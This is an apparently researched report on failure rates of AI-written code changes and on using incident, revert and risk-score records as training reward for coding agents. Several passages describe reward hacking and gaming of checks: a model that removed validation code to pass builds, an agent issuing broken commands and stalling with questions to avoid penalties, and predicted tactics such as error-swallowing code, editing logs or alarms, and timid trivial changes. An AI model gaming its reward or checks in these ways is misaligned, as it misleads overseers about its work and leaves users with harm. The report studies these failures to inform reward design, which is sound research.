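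The comparison between agents and people used only pull requests from the same period. Of the agents' 2,012 merged changes, 74 (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of people's 4,063 (2.34%). That is about one extra fix for every 75 merged changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double.

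This is the most direct evidence that agents' changes need more repairs, but changes within the same project can still differ. Agents may get different tasks than people do, and their work may receive less scrutiny. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The gap might shrink if people reviewed agents' code as carefully as they review each other's.

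A fix also requires someone to notice the fault and choose to repair it. For agents' changes, the same agent submitted 69.6% of the fixes, and repairs may have taken so little effort that it fixed small faults a person would have left alone. The fixes are also not evidence of production incidents, since many open-source projects have no production system of their own. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from agents much less capable than those of late 2026.

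Other studies of how long agents' code lasts before somebody changes it have reached contradictory results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tried to explain why. It tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests.

For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the code generally lasted longer than human-written code. For Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, the researchers first treated every line as independent. In 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, people or agents then changed Devin's lines sooner than human-written ones. But a single commit can rewrite thousands of lines, so those lines are closer to one observation than to thousands. When the researchers grouped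 lines by project to account for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a significant difference, no more than they would expect by chance. Comparisons within the same project found no significant difference.

A line of code may survive because nobody uses it, so how often developers correct code is a more useful measure of its quality than how long it lasts. In an earlier study of 182 projects, Xia and Miller found that agents' lines lasted about as long as people's but were corrected at 1.49 times the rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied the study's design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the reason for each edit. Classifications based on keywords such as "fix" matched human judgments poorly, while those made by language models matched them about as well as two people's judgments match each other.

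On balance, the open-source evidence therefore suggests that agents' changes need more repairs, though the size of the difference is uncertain. It doesn't show that agents' code would cause more incidents at a company with canary releases and automatic rollbacks.

### More changes at Spotify

Spotify's managers blame some of the company's recent problems on the pace of change rather than the quality of AI-written code. The number of changes Spotify merges each month has more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Even if each change were as safe as before, the company would have about twice as many failures.

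*AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, a September 2026 post by Singer, describes several failures. In one, an automated upgrade of a dependency (code from elsewhere that a program relies on) passed every check but failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't say whether an agent wrote the upgrade, so this can't be counted as a failure of AI-authored code without more information. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* explains that the company had automated such maintenance before it used agents. It has merged more than 2.5 million automated pull requests this way, most without human involvement.

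In June, new video podcast episodes that normally appear within minutes were delayed for hours. A scheduled job was competing with them for computing power, each episode needed more computation after a recent quality improvement, and a bug had cut capacity by about 10%. Any one of these alone might have gone unnoticed. An engineer asked which change caused the incident would have to choose among several, or blame the lack of spare capacity.

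Demand for AI also affected Spotify's users in a way that records of code changes would not show. It has made computing power scarce across the industry, so when Spotify moved traffic away from a failing region, the other regions had less room for it. Users noticed disruptions that would once have been trivial.

Singer observed that each release of the mobile app can look healthy while small regressions accumulate across releases. The change failure rate counts such a regression only if it needs urgent repair. A team that releases more often with AI's help accumulates these regressions sooner.

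The post is a company's account of its own problems, and it includes no failure rates that readers could use to test the explanation. Gergely Orosz, an outside critic, stopped publishing video podcasts on Spotify in 2026 because he had concluded that reliability "takes a back seat" across much of the company, though he was criticising its priorities and not AI-written code in particular.

### A simulation of AI's effects on DORA's metrics

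*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* uses a computer simulation to explore how AI might affect a team's metrics. Because its results follow from assumptions about how software teams work, they can show which explanations are consistent and what evidence would distinguish them, but not what AI does in real companies.

The simulation covers a year of work by a team of eight developers. Developers write changes, reviewers take them in order of arrival, and a regular deployment releases whatever has merged. The simulation treats the use of AI to write code separately from the use of agents for other work, such as testing, repairing failed builds and responding to incidents. Using AI to write code affects how many changes there are, how large they are and how many defects they contain.

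In a simulation, AI-written code raised the change failure rate for both a team with strong engineering practices and a team with weak ones. The rate rose by 7.9 percentage points for the weak team and 1.5 for the strong one, but the relative increase was larger for the strong team, at 84% compared with 34%. These figures imply that the weak team's rate went from about 23% to 31%, and the strong team's from about 1.8% to 3.3%. The simulation therefore supports DORA's claim that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses if the increase is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured relative to each team's starting rate.

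The weak team also deployed more often with AI-written code, but the entire increase consisted of unplanned repairs. Judged by deployment frequency alone, these failures would have looked like an improvement in throughput. Lead time improved only if reviewers had time to spare, because otherwise faster coding lengthened the review queue.

Results were better when agents did the other work, with deployment frequency rising by 31–34% and recovery time falling by 29–38%. The effect on stability depended on how the agents repaired failed builds. If an agent makes a build pass without fixing the defect, for example by weakening a test, the defect can reach users. Agents increased the number of defects that reached users in the strong team, because its tests had been good at catching them.

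The simulation also suggests how much real data researchers would need. In a version with 5,000 simulated teams that adopted AI at different times, detecting the effect on stability took records from about 50 teams. Detecting whether good engineering practices changed that effect took about 400. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* identifies only one published before-and-after study with all four of DORA's original metrics, by Gunawan and colleagues, which covered one team and 42 changes. That team's change failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7% with AI, a difference of about one failed change.

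## Using failure and rollback records as reward for AI-authored changes

A company can use its failure and rollback records even if it doesn't know whether AI-authored changes fail more often than human-written ones. It could do so in four ways, which differ in how strongly they push an AI system towards a good record.

| Use | What happens after a good result | Effect on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
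| Selection by track record | A source of automated changes may keep merging them without human review | None; only its permissions change |
| Filtering training data | The change goes into the training data for the next model | The model learns to imitate changes that lasted |
| Reward for each change | The change earns a reward or avoids a penalty | Training makes similar changes more likely |
| Risk score as reward | A low predicted risk earns a reward before release | Training makes low-scoring changes more likely |

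There is a detailed public example of selection by track record at Meta. No lab or company seems to have published an account of training a coding model on reverts or incidents, so arguments about this rest on calculations and on experiments with other rewards.

### Selecting sources by their track record

RADAR, Meta's system for merging low-risk changes without human review, judges the AI agent RACER separately for each runbook, or prepared prompt. Adams and colleagues list what each runbook must show over the previous 60 days:

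- no production incidents;
- a low revert rate;
- a low rate of rejection by human reviewers;
- a minimum number of merged changes.

If a runbook falls short, its changes go to human reviewers. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that people keep control of changes to the testing system. Otherwise, an agent could weaken one of the checks on its own work.

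The minimum number of changes matters because a short record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. In the part of Meta that Abreu and colleagues studied in 2023, 0.17% of changes caused an incident. A runbook limited to 10 changes a day can merge 600 in 60 days. If its changes were as risky as that average, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 600 caused an incident (0.9983⁶⁰⁰). It would take about 1,760 changes for that chance to fall to 5%. The limits on reverts and rejections help because both are more common than incidents.

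Requiring zero incidents also penalizes runbooks that merge many changes, even if their incident rate is low. Suppose a runbook merges 2,000 changes a day, the highest limit Meta allows, and causes incidents at one fiftieth of the average rate, or 0.0034%. It would cause about four incidents in 60 days and have only a 2% chance of causing none. Yet four incidents in 120,000 changes would establish with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.008%, while zero incidents in 600 changes would establish only that the rate was below 0.5%. A company could avoid this problem by limiting the upper confidence bound on the incident rate instead of the number of incidents.

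A runbook's record also depends on which code it changes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) studied how long pull requests in public projects took to resolve, and attributed about two fifths of the variation to differences between repositories. Those differences were larger for agents' pull requests than for people's. The study measured speed, not failures, but a runbook that edits only internal tools would probably cause fewer incidents than one that edits payment code, regardless of how good their prompts are.

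This use is attractive mainly because mistakes are easy to correct. If a runbook starts causing trouble, Meta can pause it without retraining anything. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that products mostly improve their agents by updating stored instructions and tools, because people can inspect and reverse such updates more easily than changes to the model itself. But a record reflects both a prompt and the model that carries it out. If Meta replaced the model behind RACER, the records from the previous 60 days would apply to a combination no longer in use.

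### Training on changes that lasted

A company could also train its next model to imitate only the changes that turned out well. Filtering out changes that caused incidents would remove only about 17 of every 10,000. A filter that keeps only code still unmodified after several months would remove far more.

Discarding code because it was later modified would discard much good code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed about 649,000 lines in 215 open-source projects for at least five months after they were merged. Developers or agents modified between a quarter and two fifths of the lines, depending on who had written them. Of the commits that modified agents' code, only 35.6% fixed bugs, while 38.3% improved the code or added features.

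Survival also depends heavily on which file the code is in. Given two files containing agents' code, one later modified and one not, a model using only the files' size and recent history identified the modified file 78% of the time. A model using the code itself did so 70% of the time. Selecting code by survival would therefore favour rarely changed files, and the next model might learn little about the frequently changed files where most work happens.

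The details of the filter matter too. In their later study, Rahman and colleagues repeated five published analyses of agents' code on their own data, and each result changed when they altered a single measurement choice. A company would select different examples depending on whether it counted reformatted lines as modified and whether it judged lines separately or the change as a whole.

### What companies use as reward today

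Most published rewards for coding models come from running the code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends tests as the main reward for systems that resolve reported bugs, supplemented by other measures such as similarity to a known fix. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for an edit that passes validation checks and 0 otherwise.

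Some companies also train on what developers do with the model's suggestions. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes a reward based on how programmers edit code in their normal work. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

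The closest published case to training on production records is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a repeating cycle of about five hours in which Cursor gives users the current version, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the new version if it passes. In a comparison between versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

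These rewards reflect what a developer thinks of an edit, usually within an hour of receiving it, and do not include reverts or incidents. Even this use of feedback is unusual, since *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes current uses of user feedback as "largely passive and offline", meaning companies extract it from old logs.

### The argument for production records

The best reason to go further than rewarding passed tests is that a model can easily pass them in the wrong way. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025), researchers at LinkedIn trained a model to repair code that failed to build, with a reward of 1 if the build succeeded. After 1,000 training steps, the model repaired 24% of the test problems, up from 17%. After 3,000 steps, its success rate reached 65%, but it achieved this by removing the validation code.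 The researchers had switched off an AI judge that would have checked for lost test coverage, to simplify the training setup.

A change that leaves a customer unable to pay is a real failure, even if the build passed. Production records can also distinguish between changes that all pass the tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) points out that one passing solution may follow the project's conventions while another weakens validation or edits code outside the task, yet both get the same pass-or-fail reward. Records from months in production might show which was better.

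For the records to work as a reward, four premises have to hold:

1. The recorded event tracks harm.
2. Engineers or software can trace it to the change that caused it.
3. It happens often enough, and soon enough, for a system to learn from it.
4. The event still tracks harm after training has pushed the system to avoid it.

### Whether the event tracks harm

Incidents meet this condition fairly well at a company like Meta, which declares them only for serious problems and has experts review them. Reverts are much weaker evidence. RADAR's changes had about one seventeenth as many incidents per revert as other changes at Meta, so penalizing every revert would mostly penalize changes that harmed nobody.

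*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closest to comparing revert rates for agents and people. Within 90 days of merging, 11.5% of people's pull requests in popular open-source projects had a revert, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The study searched for revert-like messages among later commits to the file each pull request changed most, so some of those commits may have undone other people's work. This method would also miss cases where developers rewrote the code without such a message. Users choose which agent gets which task, so Codex's lower rate than Devin's may partly reflect easier tasks.

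Suppose a company had this 11.5% revert rate and Meta's incident rate of 0.17%. Even if engineers reverted every change that caused an incident, those changes would account for only one in 68 reverts.

A small penalty for a revert is reasonable even if no user noticed the fault, because reverting takes engineers' time, but the penalty should reflect the time lost. Neither reverts nor incidents measure whether a change was useful, so the company would still need another reward for getting the work done.

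### Whether the failure can be traced

Meta's experts identify the changes behind each incident, but most companies keep less precise records. At the bank ING, for example, engineers often didn't link incidents to their causes.

Because incidents are rare, even a small rate of false blame would make the reward unreliable. Suppose 17 of 10,000 changes cause incidents and engineers identify all 17, but also wrongly blame one in every 1,000 harmless changes. That adds about 10 false penalties, so 37% of penalties would fall on harmless changes.

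Random mistakes about which change caused a failure would slow learning without biasing it, since they would affect all kinds of changes equally. Systematic mistakes are worse. For example, if engineers under pressure tend to blame the most recent change to a busy service, the AI will learn to avoid busy services.

A change labelled as an agent's may contain a person's code. Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributed to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had contributed some in 22%, and a person had made all of them in 6%. A company with its own agents could keep better records, but it would have to decide whom to reward when an engineer corrects an agent's work before merging it.

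An agent may read dozens of files and make hundreds of decisions before it submits a change, so even when a failure is traced to that change, a single penalty doesn't show which decisions caused it. *The Verification Horizon* lists this credit assignment problem as unsolved for long tasks and even harder when several agents work together.

### Whether failures come often and soon enough

At an incident rate of 0.17%, 10,000 changes yield about 17 incidents. To compare two versions of a coding system, a company would need roughly this many changes from each:

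*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two versions' true failure rates, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Changes needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Incidents: 0.17% and 0.34% | 13,800 |
| Incidents: 0.17% and 0.153% (a 10% improvement) | 880,000 |
| Incidents among very safe changes: 0.0034% and 0.0068% | 690,000 |
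| Reverts: 6.1% and 11.5% | 430 |

RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week when Adams and colleagues studied it. At that pace, it would take four to five weeks to detect a doubling of the incident rate for each version, and more than five years to detect a 10% improvement. Companies are most willing to leave the safest kinds of change to AI, but those changes provide the least information.

A reward based on reverts needs data from far fewer changes than one based on incidents, but reverts measure harm less well. Failed health checks during a canary release might be a compromise, since they are probably more common than incidents and appear within hours. But a failed check only shows which deployment failed, so a company would have to deploy each AI-authored change separately to know which one caused the failure.

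Many small, noisy adjustments can add up to an improvement without proof that each one helps, and Composer's training relies on this. But Jackson and colleagues report that even their reward is so noisy that progress requires large batches, and they have billions of tokens of user interactions for each training cycle.

Incidents would also work poorly as reward in a common training method in which the system attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences in reward. The Copilot model, for instance, trained on batches of 64 tasks with eight attempts at each. If incidents were the only reward and a company could deploy all 512 attempts separately, 42% of batches would contain no incident. For almost 99% of tasks, all eight attempts would have the same result, so there would be no difference to learn from. In practice, a company normally deploys only one solution to each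 task, so it would never learn whether the other seven would have caused incidents.

Waiting for failure records also delays the reward. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the model version they are currently training, because feedback on an older one makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. At its fastest pace, Cursor would have released 432 newer versions by the end of a 90-day wait for reverts. A company could wait only a week, but it would then reward code that fails later.

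### Whether the link survives training

People find ways to improve a failure rate without reducing harm, and a model can learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. This happened when Cursor trained Composer. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoided the penalty.

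Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, since they expected the rate of editing to fall steeply otherwise.

A model trained to write fast code for graphics processors behaved similarly. *Kevin* (2025) reports that the model optimised only the simple operations and left the important one unchanged. To prevent this, the researchers gave no reward to solutions that left such operations in their original form.

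These experiments make it likely that a system penalised for incidents or reverts would learn to make overly cautious changes, although nobody seems to have tested this. The effect would depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and an incident loses *C* points. Attempting a change is worthwhile only if its chance of causing an incident is below 1/*C*. If *C* is 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, so the system would score better by declining an average change, which has a 0.17% risk. If *C* is 100, it would attempt changes with a risk of up to 1%. A company that set a very high penalty to prevent disasters could end up with an agent that makes only trivial changes, such as correcting comments.

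Another prediction is that a penalty for reverts alone could favour code that is hard to undo. A change that converts a database to a new format, or that spreads its edits across files other developers are working on, is less likely to be reverted when it fails, because reverting it would cause more trouble. Engineers would have to repair it with a new change, so the system would avoid the penalty while users waited longer for the fix. A penalty for incidents would reduce the problem, since the failure would count however the engineers repaired it.

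Even incidents are recorded only when somebody notices the harm. A coding system could lower its recorded incident rate by writing code that ignores errors instead of reporting them, or that fails only after the company has stopped counting. No published experiment shows that training on incidents has this effect, but LinkedIn's model did remove the checks that were keeping it from getting a reward. An agent that can edit alarms and logs can also affect its own record.

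Jackson and colleagues offer the best reply, which is that real users complain when a system cheats, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. In a simulated task, the system would just get a higher score. This worked for Composer because a drop in editing shows up quickly among so many users. A habit that caused one extra incident per 10,000 changes could go unnoticed for much longer.

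### Rewarding a low risk score

A company could reward its coding system for a low commit risk score. Every change has a score before release, so this would solve the problems of scarce and delayed failure records. But the score is only a prediction from past changes, and training would push the system towards whatever lowers it, whether or not that prevents failures.

In the model that Mockus and colleagues fitted to Meta's data, having more reviewers and better test coverage raises the predicted risk, because engineers give dangerous code more scrutiny. A system rewarded for a low score from that model would be paid to have fewer reviewers and to work in files with poorer coverage. It could also gain in other ways:

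- by writing a longer test plan, whether or not the tests were any better;
- by putting code in new files instead of repairing existing ones;
- by avoiding critical services and any file that had been involved in an earlier incident, including those most in need of repair.

All of these are predictions from the signs of the model's weights. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trained a coding system on such a score.

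To partly solve the reviewer problem, Mockus and colleagues suggest replacing the actual number of reviewers with the number expected for that change. An AI system could then no longer lower its score by keeping reviewers away, but it might still lower it by making the change look like one that normally has few reviewers.

A coding agent can write everything that Meta's newer risk models read, including the title and test plan, so it might learn wording that lowers the risk score without making the code safer. Similarly, when one model repeatedly revised its work and another judged it, the judge's score could keep rising while the true quality fell, according to evidence cited in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

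Even if AI systems didn't game the reward, it would discourage a lot of harmless work. In Meta's 2023 test, about one in 140 of the riskiest 10% of changes caused an incident. A system that learned to avoid all such changes would leave about 140 tasks undone for each incident it prevented.

It might be better to reward a specific precaution. Paraspatki and colleagues describe how code authors in Meta's reviewer trial could clear a high-risk warning by adding a plan for undoing the change safely, such as a feature flag. An AI system rewarded for this would add more flags, which would often help users. Someone would still have to check that switching off the flag disabled the new code.

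### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of incidents | Blame falls on the right change | Incidents are still rare |
| Severity weights | Penalties match the harm better | A few severe incidents dominate |
| Reward for a group of changes | No need to blame a single change | Little guidance on what to do differently |
| Random audits | Hidden harm and timid work come to light | Reviewers need time and independence |
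| Veto instead of reward | Less incentive to improve the record further | An unsafe version can pass by luck |

Experts can review every incident, since 10,000 changes produce only about 17. The same number of changes would produce 1,150 reverts at the rate Kraishan found for changes written by people, so a company would probably review only a sample.

Severity weights make the reward fairer but noisier. Suppose 10,000 changes are expected to cause 17 incidents, including one severe incident with a penalty of 100 points and 16 others with a penalty of 1 point each. The severe incident accounts for 86% of the total expected penalty. By chance alone, about 37% of batches of this size would contain no severe incident, and the system would appear to have improved greatly.

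A company could instead reward a whole version of the system for its average result over thousands of changes. It would need to know only which version contributed to a failure, not which change caused it. This also works for failures that arise from several changes by the same version. But a single average over 10,000 changes gives very little information about how to write the next change. The average is mainly useful for choosing between versions, and for that the company should assign tasks at random so that no version gets easier work.

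Random audits can catch unrecorded failures, and they could also check whether each change was useful. This would reveal a system that has an excellent incident record because it avoids difficult work.

Another option is to train on a faster reward and use production records to check it. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* uses an AI grader to inspect several solutions that pass the tests, run further checks and rank them, with ties where the evidence is unclear. The goal is code that is easy to maintain and ready to merge. A company could later check whether the changes that caused incidents had ranked low, without training on the incidents.

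When an incident record is used as a veto, a bad record stops a version or runbook from merging changes without review, and a good one earns nothing extra. RADAR uses its 60-day rule this way. The coding system is rewarded for other things, such as completing tasks and passing tests, so training does not push it to make its incident record look better.

The protection weakens if the company keeps testing versions until one passes. A version as risky as Meta's average change has a 36% chance of getting through 600 changes without an incident. If engineers replace each version that fails with an equally risky one, the chance that at least one of five passes is 89%. The company could guard against this by requiring a longer incident-free record after each failed attempt.
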